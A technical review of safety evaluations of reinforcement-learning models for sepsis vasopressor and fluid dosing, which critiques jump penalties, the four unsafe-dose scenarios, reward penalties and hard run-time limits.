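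It is unclear how this penalty could influence training. A network learns by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. The recommended dose depends on the weights only through an argmax, the operation that picks the action with the highest Q. Suppose that a patient is receiving no vasopressor and the network's estimate is 8.3 for level 4 and 8.0 for level 0. It recommends level 4, so the penalty applies. If a small change in the weights lowers 8.3 to 8.2, the recommendation stays the same and so does the penalty. The gradient of the third term is therefore zero, and training gets no signal that the change was a step in the right direction. (The target in the first term also involves an argmax, but that does no harm because training treats the target as a fixed number.)

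The penalty may still have had an effect, because the program may differ from the formula. Both York papers describe the term in words as penalising the Q-values when the recommended dose jumps. The term would have a usable gradient if the code directly lowered the Q-value of the action that caused the jump, or if it replaced the single recommended dose with an average over all the doses, weighted by how strongly the network favours each one. Jia's thesis repeats the formula without explaining how the term affects the network's weights. The team has put its code on GitHub, and an assessor should check it before crediting the penalty with the improvement.

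The team introduced the new input and the new penalty together and reported no version with only one of them. If the penalty was inactive, the fall from 756 patients to 170 must have come from the new input, from chance differences between training runs, or from both. The 2021 safety analysis nevertheless lists the penalty as one of the controls on this hazard. Retraining the model without the penalty, several times with different random starting weights, would show how much the penalty contributes.

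### Eight percent against three

The modified policy would recommend a large jump for about 79 of every 1,000 patients like those in the test, while doctors made one for about 26. With 2,160 patients, the margin of error on each figure is about one percentage point, so the gap cannot be explained by which patients happened to be in the test. The modification removed 84% of the original policy's excess over doctors. The team considered the remaining difference small enough to satisfy R0, although the modified policy still recommends large jumps for about three times as many patients as doctors did.

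Part of the improvement may have come from recommending vasopressors less often, because a patient who never receives one cannot have a jump. The modified policy recommended a vasopressor at 24% of steps, down from 38%. If jumps had fallen only in proportion to vasopressor use, about 480 patients would still have had one, so the lower use is unlikely to explain most of the reduction. The doctors' figure also looks less demanding as a benchmark, because many of their patients never received a vasopressor. A fairer comparison would include only patients who received the drug under each policy.

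Fang and colleagues' results show that a low jump rate can be misleading. They retrained a sepsis policy with a hand-written safety rule, and large jumps fell to 0%, but only because the policy never recommended any vasopressor. They then had a second network learn the safety rule from doctors' behaviour, which also eliminated large jumps. They consider this version not overly conservative, but its highest dose was 0.11 µg/kg/min, while 2.27% of doctors' doses in the same data exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min. Either policy would have badly undertreated patients in severe shock. York's modified policy does not have this problem, since it still recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. But R0 alone would not have ruled the problem out, so a requirement on jumps needs to be paired with one on untreated low blood pressure.

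The benchmark is also ageing. Carey and colleagues point out that doctors now use more vasopressor than they did in the years the Boston records cover. Doctors' rate of jumps might therefore be different in recent patients, and R0 does not specify which period's practice the model should resemble.

### Jumps that do not count

A change from level 1 to level 4 is a jump of 0.746, just under the threshold. It is 95% as large as the jump from level 0 to level 4, and the clinical difference between the two jumps is negligible for a patient on a very low dose of norepinephrine. The 2021 paper nevertheless groups the smaller jump with changes of zero under "small-medium". A policy could therefore pass the test by recommending 0.04 at one step and 0.786 at the next. The penalty uses the same threshold, so the third term of the loss would not discourage this.

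The 2020 paper includes a graph of every patient's largest jump, and the team reports that the modified policy is much smoother overall. This is some evidence that the policy did not simply reduce large jumps to just below 0.75. But neither paper gives the number of patients with jumps between 0.5 and 0.75, which readers would need to be sure. Because the team used the 0.75 threshold in training and then tested at 0.75 on the same 2,160 patients, results at other thresholds and on new patients would be more convincing.

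Using medians also distorts the size of some changes. A rise from 0.45 to 1.005 counts as no change because both doses are in level 4, although it more than doubles an already high dose. But a rise from 0.449 to 0.45 counts as 0.516 because it crosses into level 4. Since the measure uses absolute size, it combines sudden rises with sudden drops, which cause different injuries and need different safeguards. It also counts a patient with one large jump the same as a patient with ten.

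A more basic limit is that nobody followed the model's advice. The team compared consecutive doses under each policy, but the patient's condition at every step resulted from the doctors' treatment. Suppose that the model recommends 0.786 at noon, the doctor gives fluid instead, the blood pressure recovers, and at four o'clock the model recommends no vasopressor. This counts as a jump of 0.786 even though the second recommendation is sensible and the patient never received the first. The count can also miss a dangerous change, which is more worrying. If the model recommends 0.786 at every step to a patient whose doctor is giving none, the count is zero, yet a doctor who accepted the advice at any point would cause the sudden change in dose that the team set out to prevent. The danger depends on the gap between the recommended dose and the patient's current dose, so an assessor should measure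 that gap as well.

### The cost of the safer policy

The estimated values in the results table suggest that modifying the policy for safety removed about three-quarters of its apparent benefit. The unmodified policy scored 3.74 above the doctors, and the modified one scored 0.91 above them. To estimate these values, the team fitted a model of how patients' conditions change after each dose, used it to predict what would happen where a policy departed from the doctors' choices, and added up the discounted rewards. Jia's thesis presents the result as a reasonable balance of benefit and risk, because the modified policy still scores higher than the doctors and is safer by clinical standards.

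Whether the exchange was a good one depends on how often a large jump does serious harm, which the experiment did not measure. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. The loss of 2.83 points per patient, over 2,160 patients, is about 6,100 points. A death instead of a survival costs 30 points, so this is equivalent to about 200 deaths. The modification spared 586 patients a large jump. If the estimates are accurate and include none of the harm from jumps, a jump would have to kill about 35% of the patients who would otherwise have survived it before the change paid for itself. (This leaves out discounting, which would raise the figure.)

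Few doctors would expect a jump to be that deadly. The modification may have given up more than it saved, but it is more plausible that much of the unmodified policy's extra value never existed. Doctors made large jumps in only about 3% of patients, so the model had few examples from which to learn what follows one, and its predictions for the other patients were largely guesswork. Such estimates are often unreliable anyway, and the team published no margin of error. It would be a mistake to cite 10.9 as the benefit that patients lose through safety, or 8.07 as evidence that the modified policy would do better than doctors.

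### A follow-up in pregnant patients

An average jump rate could also hide a group of patients for whom the advice is worse. Carey and colleagues, who included two of the York model's developers, looked at sepsis during or after pregnancy. Doctors disagree about whether to treat these patients differently. The clinicians they consulted said British doctors tend to give these patients less vasopressor, probably because the doctors fear for the baby or because the ward cannot provide the drug.

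The team found 74 eligible intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III and compared them with 370 randomly chosen controls of the same sex and within five years in age. The groups were similarly ill, with mean initial SOFA scores of 6.7 and 6.9 and a 90-day mortality of about 30% in both. Doctors had given the controls slightly more vasopressor. The model's recommendations differed less between the groups than the doctors' decisions did. The team concluded that the model appeared safe and fair for pregnant patients, but warned that the sample was too small for a strong conclusion.

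Similar advice is fair only if the two groups need similar treatment, and doctors disagree about whether they do. The team reasoned that patients should get the same treatment until there is evidence for a difference. This is a defensible default, but it can't show that the shared advice is right for either group.

Carey and colleagues also did not test for the York hazard in these patients. They mention the rate of change of vasopressor doses as their main safety concern, but they report how often the model recommended each dose, not how often it jumped between doses. Even a direct count would have been imprecise. If the true rate of patients with a large jump were 8%, that would be about six of the 74, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 14%. Many of the 74 had probably also been in the training data, because the group included every eligible patient in the database and the team trained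 the model on most of the database's sepsis patients.

The follow-up was more informative about another part of the York work, in which Jia and colleagues in 2020 ranked the model's inputs by their influence on whether it recommended a vasopressor. They wanted to check that its advice rested on sensible clinical signs. They scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse a simpler model became at predicting the recommendations. The SOFA score ranked first, white blood cell count was also high on the list, and gender was among the least important. White blood cell count is normally higher in pregnancy, so a model could mistake a healthy value for a sign of infection.

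Carey and colleagues trained ten models in the same way and ranked the inputs for each. The rankings varied so much that many inputs could have changed places, and gender now appeared in the leading group alongside the SOFA score. They concluded that ranking inputs this way was not useful for evaluating the model. Yet they also cited the absence of risky inputs near the top of the ranking as evidence that the model treats pregnant patients consistently, and the ranking is too unstable to support that. The same instability weakens York's earlier claim that the modified policy relies on sensible signs, because York based it on a single ranking.

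## Checking recommendations against four unsafe dosing scenarios

The York experiment looked for dangerous changes between doses, while Festor and colleagues tested the original AI Clinician for doses that are dangerous on their own. They described four situations in which an extreme dose, or no dose at all, could harm the patient, and counted how often the AI and the doctors made that choice in the Boston records. The AI did so less often than the doctors in three of the situations, and in the fourth the difference was not significant. But its overall advantage was small, and some of the decisions the team labelled unsafe were probably sensible.

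### Four extreme doses

According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the work began when Jia pointed out that the AI Clinician had no fixed rule to stop it from making an obviously dangerous decision. The developers compare such a decision to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. Avoiding walls makes a car safer, though not safe in every situation.

The team's intensive-care doctors, including two of the AI Clinician's developers, then chose the scenarios. They chose only extreme doses because nobody knows the ideal dose for a given patient. Expert clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds, as far as the data in hospital records allowed.

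The definitions use mean arterial pressure (MAP) and central venous pressure (CVP), both in mm Hg. CVP is the pressure in the large veins near the heart and a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Cumulative fluid balance is all the recorded fluid a patient has received minus all the recorded fluid lost.

| Scenario | Patient | Unsafe action | Feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Organ failure and death from untreated low pressure |
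| B | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | Organ failure, bleeding or stroke from excessive pressure |
| C | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | A patient who is probably short of fluid goes untreated |
| D | MAP of at least 75, CVP of at least 15, and a fluid balance above 10 litres | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | Fluid builds up, which raises the risk of organ failure |

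A patient receives about half a litre a day at 20 mL per hour and nearly six litres a day at 240 mL per hour. The cut-off of 55 in scenario A is well below the traditional target of 65, so the scenario does not include an untreated patient with a pressure of 60.

Festor and colleagues borrowed safety constraints from the monitoring of autonomous machines. A constraint can block an action that would endanger a safe system, or trigger a correction that returns an endangered system to safety. Scenarios B and D mostly call for blocking, because the pressure is already adequate and the extra dose creates the danger. Scenarios A and C call for a correction, so a system that simply refuses to give large doses would handle them badly, even though it would do well on B and D.

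The University of York's project page mentions five scenarios, while the published article has four. The difference may be a mistake or reflect an earlier count. An assessor should still ask what the fifth was, because leaving out a scenario after seeing its result would make the AI look safer than it is.

### Hours rather than decisions

The team examined 984,269 "decision points". The article's main text does not give the length of one, but an hour would fit if the team used the same patients as in 2018. Those 17,083 admissions, with at most 72 hours of data each, could give up to 1.23 million hourly points, and the article also states its fluid limits per hour. The AI Clinician's usual four-hour steps would be too long, because the same admissions would give at most about 307,000 of them, less than a third of the reported number.

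A doctor does not make a new decision about the vasopressor every hour. If a patient's blood pressure stays at 52 for six hours and the doctor has decided to tolerate it, an hourly tally counts that one decision as six unsafe ones. The counts are therefore closer to hours of exposure than to numbers of mistakes.

The dose limits also differ from those of the 2018 system, whose highest bands began at 0.45 µg/kg/min of vasopressor and about 130 mL of fluid per hour. The team may have redrawn the bands for hourly data. If so, the team tested a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, and an assessor would need to confirm that this version gives the same advice as the published one.

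### The comparison with doctors

For each scenario, the team took the N points at which a patient met the conditions and calculated the share of unsafe actions under the doctors, p_doctors, and under the AI, p_AI. It then tested whether the gap was larger than chance would explain, using

z = (p_AI − p_doctors) / √(p(1 − p) · 2/N),

where p is the average of the two shares. (The printed formula averages the doctors' share with itself, which looks like a misprint.) If the two true rates were equal, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so a value outside that range counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

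The last column below shows the approximate smallest difference, in percentage points, that would be significant, calculated by applying this formula to the doctors' rates.

| Scenario | Points at risk | Share of all points | Doctors' unsafe actions | AI compared with doctors | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29,089 | 3.0% | 15,630 (53.7%) | Fewer | 0.8 |
| B | 118,869 | 12.1% | 2,986 (2.5%) | Fewer | 0.13 |
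| C | 661 | 0.07% | 356 (53.8%) | No significant difference | 5.4 |
| D | 9,409 | 1.0% | 3,517 (37.4%) | Fewer | 1.4 |

Scenario C is so rare that the test could have missed a difference of five percentage points between the AI and the doctors in either direction. In scenario B, a difference of about 150 out of 118,869 data points would be statistically significant. Statistical significance is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the AI was.

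No agreed cut-off separates low or high blood pressure from normal, so the team repeated each test with a range of cut-offs, and the pattern held. The result therefore doesn't depend on one threshold that happened to favour the AI. The repeated tests are weaker evidence than several independent confirmations, because most patients with a pressure below 55 also count when the limit is 57. The limits on CVP, fluid balance and dose could be varied in the same way.

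The article plots the AI's rate in each scenario without listing the figures, but its totals allow a rough calculation for scenario A. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe recommendations across the four scenarios, 6% fewer than the doctors' total. Its rates in B, C and D were no higher than the doctors', so those three account for at most 6,859 of them. That leaves at least 13,220 in scenario A, so the AI recommended almost no treatment for very low blood pressure at 45% or more of the points at risk, compared with 54% for the doctors.

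Festor and colleagues conclude that the AI Clinician showed "desirable behaviour" in the four scenarios. This is hard to accept for scenario A. If leaving such patients untreated is as dangerous as the team's definition implies, a system that recommends it nearly half the time is unsafe, even if doctors do it more often. If it is often harmless, the system's lower rate is not much of an improvement.

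### How surprising the results were

The AI Clinician's developers had known since 2018 that it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Such a policy should do well in scenario D, where the error is too much fluid, and in scenario A, where a vasopressor alone is enough to avoid the unsafe label. Success in these two scenarios is a useful check but adds little new information. Scenario C is a harder test because the error is to give no fluid, and the AI showed no clear advantage there.

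Scenario B is the most informative success, because one might expect a policy that favours vasopressors to overuse them when blood pressure is high. The 2018 restriction to treatments that doctors used fairly often may partly explain this result. Doctors seldom gave the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure, so the AI may not have had that option in many patient states. The restriction is still a safety feature, but it depends on doctors' habits in the training data and would not block a dangerous treatment that doctors gave often.

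The test also used the records the AI had learned from. The rates could differ in new patients, particularly in hospitals that don't treat sepsis the way the Boston one does. Running the four scenarios on the developers' second database would be an obvious next step.

### Which patients received the unsafe doses

The team next looked for patient features associated with doctors' unsafe actions. For each scenario, it trained a gradient boosting model to predict whether the doctor would take the unsafe action. This type of model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team then calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the patient's features and show whether each feature raised or lowered it.

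| Scenario | Features that went with the unsafe action | The team's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low SOFA score, low lactate, no sedation, little fluid so far | Doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well |
| B | High SOFA score, high urine output | Very ill patients needed high doses at first, and staff left them on those doses by mistake |
| C | Low SOFA score, low fluid balance, low urine output | Similar to A, but with some patients who were probably short of fluid |
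| D | High fluid balance, low urine output | Doctors gave fluid in the hope of restoring urine output |

According to the explanation for scenario D, doctors often give more fluid to help the kidneys when a patient passes little urine, although this may fail to improve the kidneys' blood supply and can do harm. The high urine output in scenario B may simply result from the high blood pressure.

Some of these associations result partly from how the variables are measured. The SOFA score gives up to four points for vasopressor treatment but only one for low blood pressure without it, so a patient on no vasopressor will tend to score lower than an otherwise equally ill patient on the maximum dose. The low SOFA scores in scenario A are therefore weak evidence that those patients were well. Their low lactate is better evidence, because it does not depend on which drugs the doctor chose. In scenario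 D, the patients with a high fluid balance are largely those whose doctors had been giving them a lot of fluid all along, as the team recognised.

The analysis explains only the doctors' choices, and a similar analysis of the AI's choices would be at least as useful to an assessor. If the AI left low blood pressure untreated mainly in patients with normal lactate, it might have learned from the doctors to tolerate mild cases. The same overall rate would be much more worrying if those patients had high lactate, because their tissues were already short of oxygen.

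### Reasons for breaking the rules

*Rewards and reprimands* describes the chosen treatments as ["unquestionably dangerous"](#), but the article acknowledges that doctors probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly.

Low blood pressure in dying patients is one example. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, and argue that the remaining underdosing should mostly reflect pressures such as limited time or resources. They accept that some dying patients stayed in the data, inflating the doctors' unsafe rate and distorting what the AI learned. This is likely under the 2018 exclusion rule, which removed patients who had received a vasopressor, were off it by the end of the record, and died within the next 24 hours. A patient whose family and doctors had decided against vasopressors from the start would remain, and could add an unsafe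 point to scenario A for every hour of low pressure.

Even in patients with a good chance of recovery, a blood pressure of 55 does not clearly separate safe from unsafe. Habli and colleagues had already noted that a single blood-pressure target does not suit everyone with sepsis. A patient whose pressure is usually low, and who is awake and passing urine, may need only close monitoring.

In scenario B, some patients need a high blood pressure. The team gives traumatic brain injury and bleeding around the brain as examples. After such a bleed, the brain's arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to push enough blood through them. About 9% of the Boston admissions had a neurological main diagnosis, and a few patients who need a high pressure could greatly affect the count. Fifty patients who each spent 60 hours at a high pressure on the maximum dose would produce 3,000 unsafe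 points, slightly more than the doctors' whole total. For these patients, the test would credit the AI for recommending a lower dose that could deprive the brain of blood.

The 2018 team recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each time step but averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate, which creates another problem for scenario B. If the 2022 data were prepared the same way, a doctor who sees the blood pressure overshoot and promptly cuts a maximum dose can still be counted as unsafe, because the recorded dose is the one from before the cut.

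Scenarios C and D depend on CVP, which the team calls a poor proxy for fluid volume but the closest one in the data. A ventilator raises chest pressure and therefore CVP, and more than half of the Boston patients were on one. A weak heart can also raise CVP in a patient who has no excess fluid. Scenario D also requires a 10-litre fluid balance, which makes it more convincing than CVP alone would, but the recorded balance omits fluid lost through the skin and breath. After several days of fever, the true surplus could be much smaller than the recorded 10 litres.

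Doctors gave the maximum amount of fluid in 37% of scenario D points, which is surprisingly often for an obviously dangerous action. One possible reason is that the 2018 data counted blood products as fluid, so a transfusion for a bleeding patient could look like unsafe fluid dosing. Uncertainty about the best fluid strategy is a weaker explanation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that recent trials have not settled whether a generous or restrictive strategy is better, but those trials concern early treatment, and a patient with a 10-litre surplus is usually well past that stage.

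These objections matter because the comparison counts overruling a good decision as an improvement, just as it counts correcting a mistake. Suppose doctors leave 540 of 1,000 low-pressure points untreated, 400 for good reasons and 140 by mistake. An AI that leaves 500 untreated would appear safer even if it repeated all 140 mistakes and recommended unnecessary drugs at 40 points where the doctors were right to wait.

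Case review could separate the two. MIMIC-III includes clinicians' notes, so independent doctors could read a sample of the cases in which the AI and the treating doctor disagreed, without knowing which choice was whose. In scenario C they could review all 356 unsafe points. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that the group later did something similar for a simulation study. The group tried out six invented cases on other doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. Those cases came with a full clinical picture, whereas scenarios A to D use two to four numbers to classify a dose, so doctors might well agree less often with the scenarios' ratings.

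### Repeated points and shared advice

The z-test assumes that every point is an independent observation. In fact one patient can contribute dozens of points, and a patient whose low pressure goes untreated at noon will often still be untreated at one o'clock. If each patient contributes m points on average and the correlation between points from the same patient is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

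1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each patient contributes ten points and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the gap needed for significance in scenario A rises from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. The effect could be severe in scenario C, because the 661 points may come from only a few dozen patients.

The test also treats the doctors and the AI as if they had faced separate groups of patients, although it compares them at the same points. This error usually works in the opposite direction, because a paired test would detect a smaller gap if both tend to make the unsafe choice for the same patients. Resampling whole patients and recalculating the difference between the AI and the doctors each time would deal with both problems.

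The AI Clinician's recommendations are even less independent. It has 750 states and gives the same advice to all patients in the same state, so the 984,269 points produce at most 750 different decisions, one for about every 1,300 points. Changing the advice for a single state could switch hundreds of points from unsafe to safe.

This grouping also limits how closely the AI's recommendations can follow any threshold. The clustering algorithm uses dozens of variables and doesn't take the four scenarios into account. One state may contain two patients with similar results except that one has a pressure of 53 and the other has a pressure of 62. Both get the same recommendation, although under scenario A "no treatment" is unsafe only for the patient with a pressure of 53.

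The AI also has little data to learn from in rare situations. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) adapted the AI Clinician's data to a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Uncertainty due to lack of data was high only in rare states. Few patients meet the conditions of scenario C, so the advice they receive may rest on few comparable cases, and the test has little power to show whether that advice is bad.

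### Situations that the doctors created

As in the York test, the patients' condition at every point resulted from their doctors' treatment. So the comparison shows what the AI would recommend next, but not how often patients would reach the four dangerous situations if doctors followed its advice from the start.

The bias could favour either the AI or the doctors. The AI recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, so its patients might spend more time with high blood pressure. If it halved the rate of unsafe doses in scenario B but doubled the hours at high pressure, the number of unsafe doses would be unchanged. In scenario D the AI may be better than the test suggests, because it recommends less fluid overall and so fewer of its patients should reach a surplus of 10 litres.

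Festor and colleagues did not estimate patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, because it is difficult to judge one policy from records produced under another. The study therefore provides no evidence that avoiding the four unsafe actions would have prevented deaths or organ failure in these patients. Support for the claim that it would comes from the clinical literature and from the doctors who wrote the definitions.

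### Hazards outside the four scenarios

The team acknowledges that many hazards are harder to define and that a fully developed system would have to address them. Its examples involve giving fluid boluses (large volumes given quickly) to patients with congestive heart failure, fluid in the lungs or acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe form of lung failure). A weak heart may be unable to pump the extra fluid, which can collect in the lungs and make breathing harder.

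Heart failure is a serious omission because about 30% of the Boston admissions had a history of it. Scenario D would catch few of the dangerous doses because it requires a surplus of more than 10 litres, and far less can harm a patient with a failing heart. A new scenario would be fairly easy to write because the diagnosis is already in the database, but identifying a bolus would be harder. Half a litre over 15 minutes is a very different treatment for such a patient from half a litre over four hours, but both are the same action for the AI Clinician, which recommends only a total for each four-hour step.

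The scenarios also miss less extreme versions of the errors they cover. A patient whose pressure stays at 58 for a day without treatment does not trigger scenario A, and a patient with a pressure of 110 who receives 0.6 µg/kg/min of vasopressor does not trigger scenario B. Using only extreme cases makes the labels easier to defend, but it leaves most of the range of possible doses untested. The four scenarios cover at most 16% of the decision points, and any recommendation would pass at the rest.

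## Retraining with penalties, and what a hard dose limit would add

After testing the original AI Clinician, Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty for every unsafe dose. The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors in the Boston records. But the original policy had already made fewer than the doctors, and retraining reduced its unsafe choices by only about 6%. A penalty lowers the estimated value of a dose without forbidding it, so the retrained policy can still recommend any dose the team called unsafe.

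### Thirty points for each unsafe dose

The new reward keeps the ±100 for survival or death and subtracts 30 points at every decision point that matches one of the four unsafe scenarios. The AI treated nobody during training, so the penalties could apply only to what doctors had done, although *Rewards and reprimands*, from the University of York, describes them as applying to the AI's own suggestions. If a doctor left a patient with a pressure of 50 untreated, that step now loses 30 points, and the AI's estimate for "no treatment" in similar patients falls.

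The team learned the new policy by Q-learning, which goes through the recorded steps and adjusts one estimate at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward at that step, including any penalty, s′ is the patient's next state, γ is the discount factor and α sets how much each record changes the estimate. The 2018 system used policy iteration instead of Q-learning. The published comparison does not include a policy trained by Q-learning without penalties, so the change of algorithm could account for part of the difference between the original and retrained policies.

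Q-learning also needs a starting value for treatments that no doctor tried in a given state. Zero is a common choice, but it can make an untried dose look better than every recorded dose once deaths and penalties have pushed the recorded doses' values below zero. The 2018 system avoided this by excluding rare treatments, and an assessor should check that the retrained version does too.

The team found the figure of 30 by trial and error and reports that it was "necessary and sufficient" to alter the policy. This is a weak standard for a safety control because it sets no target for the new policy's unsafe rate. Results for penalties of 60 or 120 points would have shown how much further the rate could fall, and with what trade-offs.

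Survival scores 200 points more than death, so 30 points equal a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. If the model estimates that a patient with very low blood pressure has an 80% chance of surviving untreated and a 60% chance with a vasopressor, it will still recommend no treatment.

### Twelve percent or six

| Policy | Unsafe choices | Share of 984,269 points | Change from doctors | Change from original AI |
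|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | −7% | |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | −12% | −6% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12% advantage over doctors, but the original model already had more than half of that advantage before retraining. The article gives the original's advantage as 6%, though the counts work out to 6.6%. Retraining removed 1,150 unsafe choices, which is fewer than the number of data points in an average state, so new advice in only a few states could explain the whole improvement.

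The doctors' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some points may belong to two scenarios, for example when a patient with high blood pressure and a large fluid surplus receives the maximum of both treatments, or there may be an arithmetic error. With the larger total, the retrained policy's count would be 16% below the doctors', but its 6% improvement on the original policy would not change.

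The article is inconsistent about where the retrained policy improved on the original. Its table shows a lower unsafe rate in three scenarios and no significant difference in the fourth, but the text reports the improvement without mentioning an exception.

Most of the remaining unsafe choices must be in scenario A, untreated low blood pressure. Even if the retrained policy did no better than the doctors in scenarios B and D and chose wrongly at every point in C, those three scenarios would account for at most 7,164 of its 18,929 unsafe choices. That leaves at least 11,765 in scenario A, so even after retraining, the AI Clinician recommended almost no treatment at 40% or more of the points with a pressure below 55.

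The team again tested on the training records and chose the penalty size by watching how the policy changed. The improvement in new patients is therefore more likely to be below 6% than above.

### Why some choices change and others stay

A penalty is a soft constraint, so a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. As an example, patients in two invented states have very low blood pressure. The policy recommends the action in bold.

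| State | Action | Value before | Value after a 30-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No treatment | **62** | 32 |
| 1 | Low-dose vasopressor | 45 | **45** |
| 2 | No treatment | **70** | **40** |
| 2 | Low-dose vasopressor | 30 | 30 |

In state 1, "no treatment" led by 17 points, so the penalty reverses the choice. In state 2, "no treatment" led by 40 points and is still recommended. A penalty of 50 would change both recommendations, but it would not be enough in any state where the gap was 60.

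Grouping patients into states weakens the penalty further. The AI Clinician learns one value for each action in a state, averaged over all the patients there who received it. If only a share f of them met the unsafe scenario, the average penalty is 30f, and the choice changes only when

Q(s, unsafe) − Q(s, safe) < 30f.

Suppose that half the untreated patients in state 1 had pressures below 55 and the other half had pressures around 60. The average penalty is then 15, which lowers the score for "no treatment" from 62 to 47, still above the vasopressor's 45. The patients below 55 would still be advised no treatment, even though every one of their untreated records carried a penalty. This assumes that the retrained version kept the 2018 states. If it did, raising the penalty would help less than making sure that no state mixes patients on both sides of a safety threshold.

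The same penalty can be too strong over a whole stay. If the team applied it hourly, seven hours of untreated low pressure would subtract 210 points, more than the 200-point difference between survival and death. A patient who survived after those seven hours would score −110, lower than the −100 for a patient who died without receiving any unsafe dose. Festor and colleagues thought that doctors often tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, so some good outcomes may score lower than a death under the new reward.

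### The shift to low-dose vasopressors

The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original. Festor and colleagues suggest that the policy was correcting the untreated low blood pressure in scenarios A and C. This explanation fits A, where any vasopressor avoids the penalty, but it fits C less well, because only fluid avoids the penalty there and those patients probably need fluid most.

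Even in scenario A, a dose too low to help the patient can still count as treatment under the definition. The lowest vasopressor band of the 2018 system starts at 0.001 µg/kg/min. A patient with a pressure of 45 who received that dose would count as treated, but few doctors would expect it to make a difference. Training favours the action that avoids the penalty with the smallest loss of estimated value, which may well be a token dose. The article shows how often each policy recommended each of the 25 actions across all patients. The same breakdown for scenario A alone would show whether the policies recommended useful doses for those patients.

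The shift also affects patients outside the scenarios. If the advice for a state changes from no treatment to a low-dose vasopressor, it also changes for patients in that state with a pressure of 65 or 70. The York hazard analysis lists an unnecessary vasopressor as a hazard, but none of the four scenarios covers it.

### Removing a dose or blocking it

Jia had found that the AI Clinician lacked a hard-coded rule against dangerous doses, and the penalties did not add one. All 25 actions remained available to the retrained policy, although the team describes its aim as limiting the AI's "action space".

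Engineers could impose a hard limit during training by removing an action from those available in a state, so that the policy picks the best remaining one. They could also leave the policy unchanged and add a run-time filter that checks each recommendation against the patient's latest measurements and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

| Control | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Nothing about any single recommendation | A large gap in estimated value outweighs it, and mixed states dilute it |
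| Removing the action from a state | The policy never picks that dose in that state | Patients in the state who do not meet the rule lose the option too |
| Run-time filter | No recommendation that breaks a rule reaches the doctor, provided that the data and the code are correct | Wrong readings, patients who need an exception, and dangers that no rule covers |

A filter is the better choice for the AI Clinician because it can use the blood pressure directly. But if engineers add the filter after training, the policy's estimates will still be based on actions that the filter blocks. For example, a large vasopressor dose at noon may score well only because the policy would stop the drug at four o'clock, which the filter may not allow. Training the policy with the filter's rules in force would correct the estimates.

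A filter that used the four scenarios as its rules would cut the 18,929 unsafe choices to zero, but that would show only that the engineers had coded the rules correctly. To find out whether patients were safer, an assessor would need to examine what the system recommended instead.

Choosing a replacement is easy in scenarios B and D, where the filter can block the maximum dose and offer the next band down. It is harder in scenarios A and C, where the filter blocks a recommendation to give too little treatment, because the policy's next choice might be the token dose described above. The filter could instead withhold the recommendation and warn the doctor that the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low. That is probably the safest option, but the system would then offer no dose when the patient most needs one.

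Hard limits also fail when the measurements are wrong. A pressure sensor mounted 20 cm too high reads about 15 mm Hg too low, so a true pressure of 67 appears as 52, and the filter would reject sensible advice to wait. A patient with a bleed around the brain may need the high pressure that scenario B forbids. Thresholds can even cause sudden dose changes, the hazard that the York team studied. If a patient's pressure moves between 94 and 96, the filter will allow the maximum vasopressor dose at one step and block it at the next, and the dose will change suddenly unless the replacement is close to the previous dose.

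The choice between a penalty and a hard limit depends on whether to trust the model's estimate or the doctors' rule when they conflict. In state 2 of the example, a hard limit would overrule an estimated advantage of 40 points, or 20 percentage points of survival. If the estimate were right, the limit would harm patients. But such estimates are least reliable in rare and extreme situations, where the model has few records to learn from, so the rule deserves more trust there. Doctors should still have a documented way to override it.

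No public source shows that later versions of the AI Clinician have a hard limit. Imperial College London's trial registry entries for two of these versions mention no rule that blocks a dose. *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* covers the version that ran in the background on hospital data. In that study, doctors rate each suggested dose from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". *AI Clinician XP2* covers the bedside version. Registry entries often omit details of the software, so a limit may exist, but a safety case could not rely on it until the developers documented and tested it.

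### Constraints on the average patient

Newer methods set a limit on unsafe outcomes instead of penalizing them. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trained sepsis policies on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Their method, OGSRL, looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected total "cost", a measure of unsafe outcomes, below a fixed limit. A policy incurs this cost when a patient's oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

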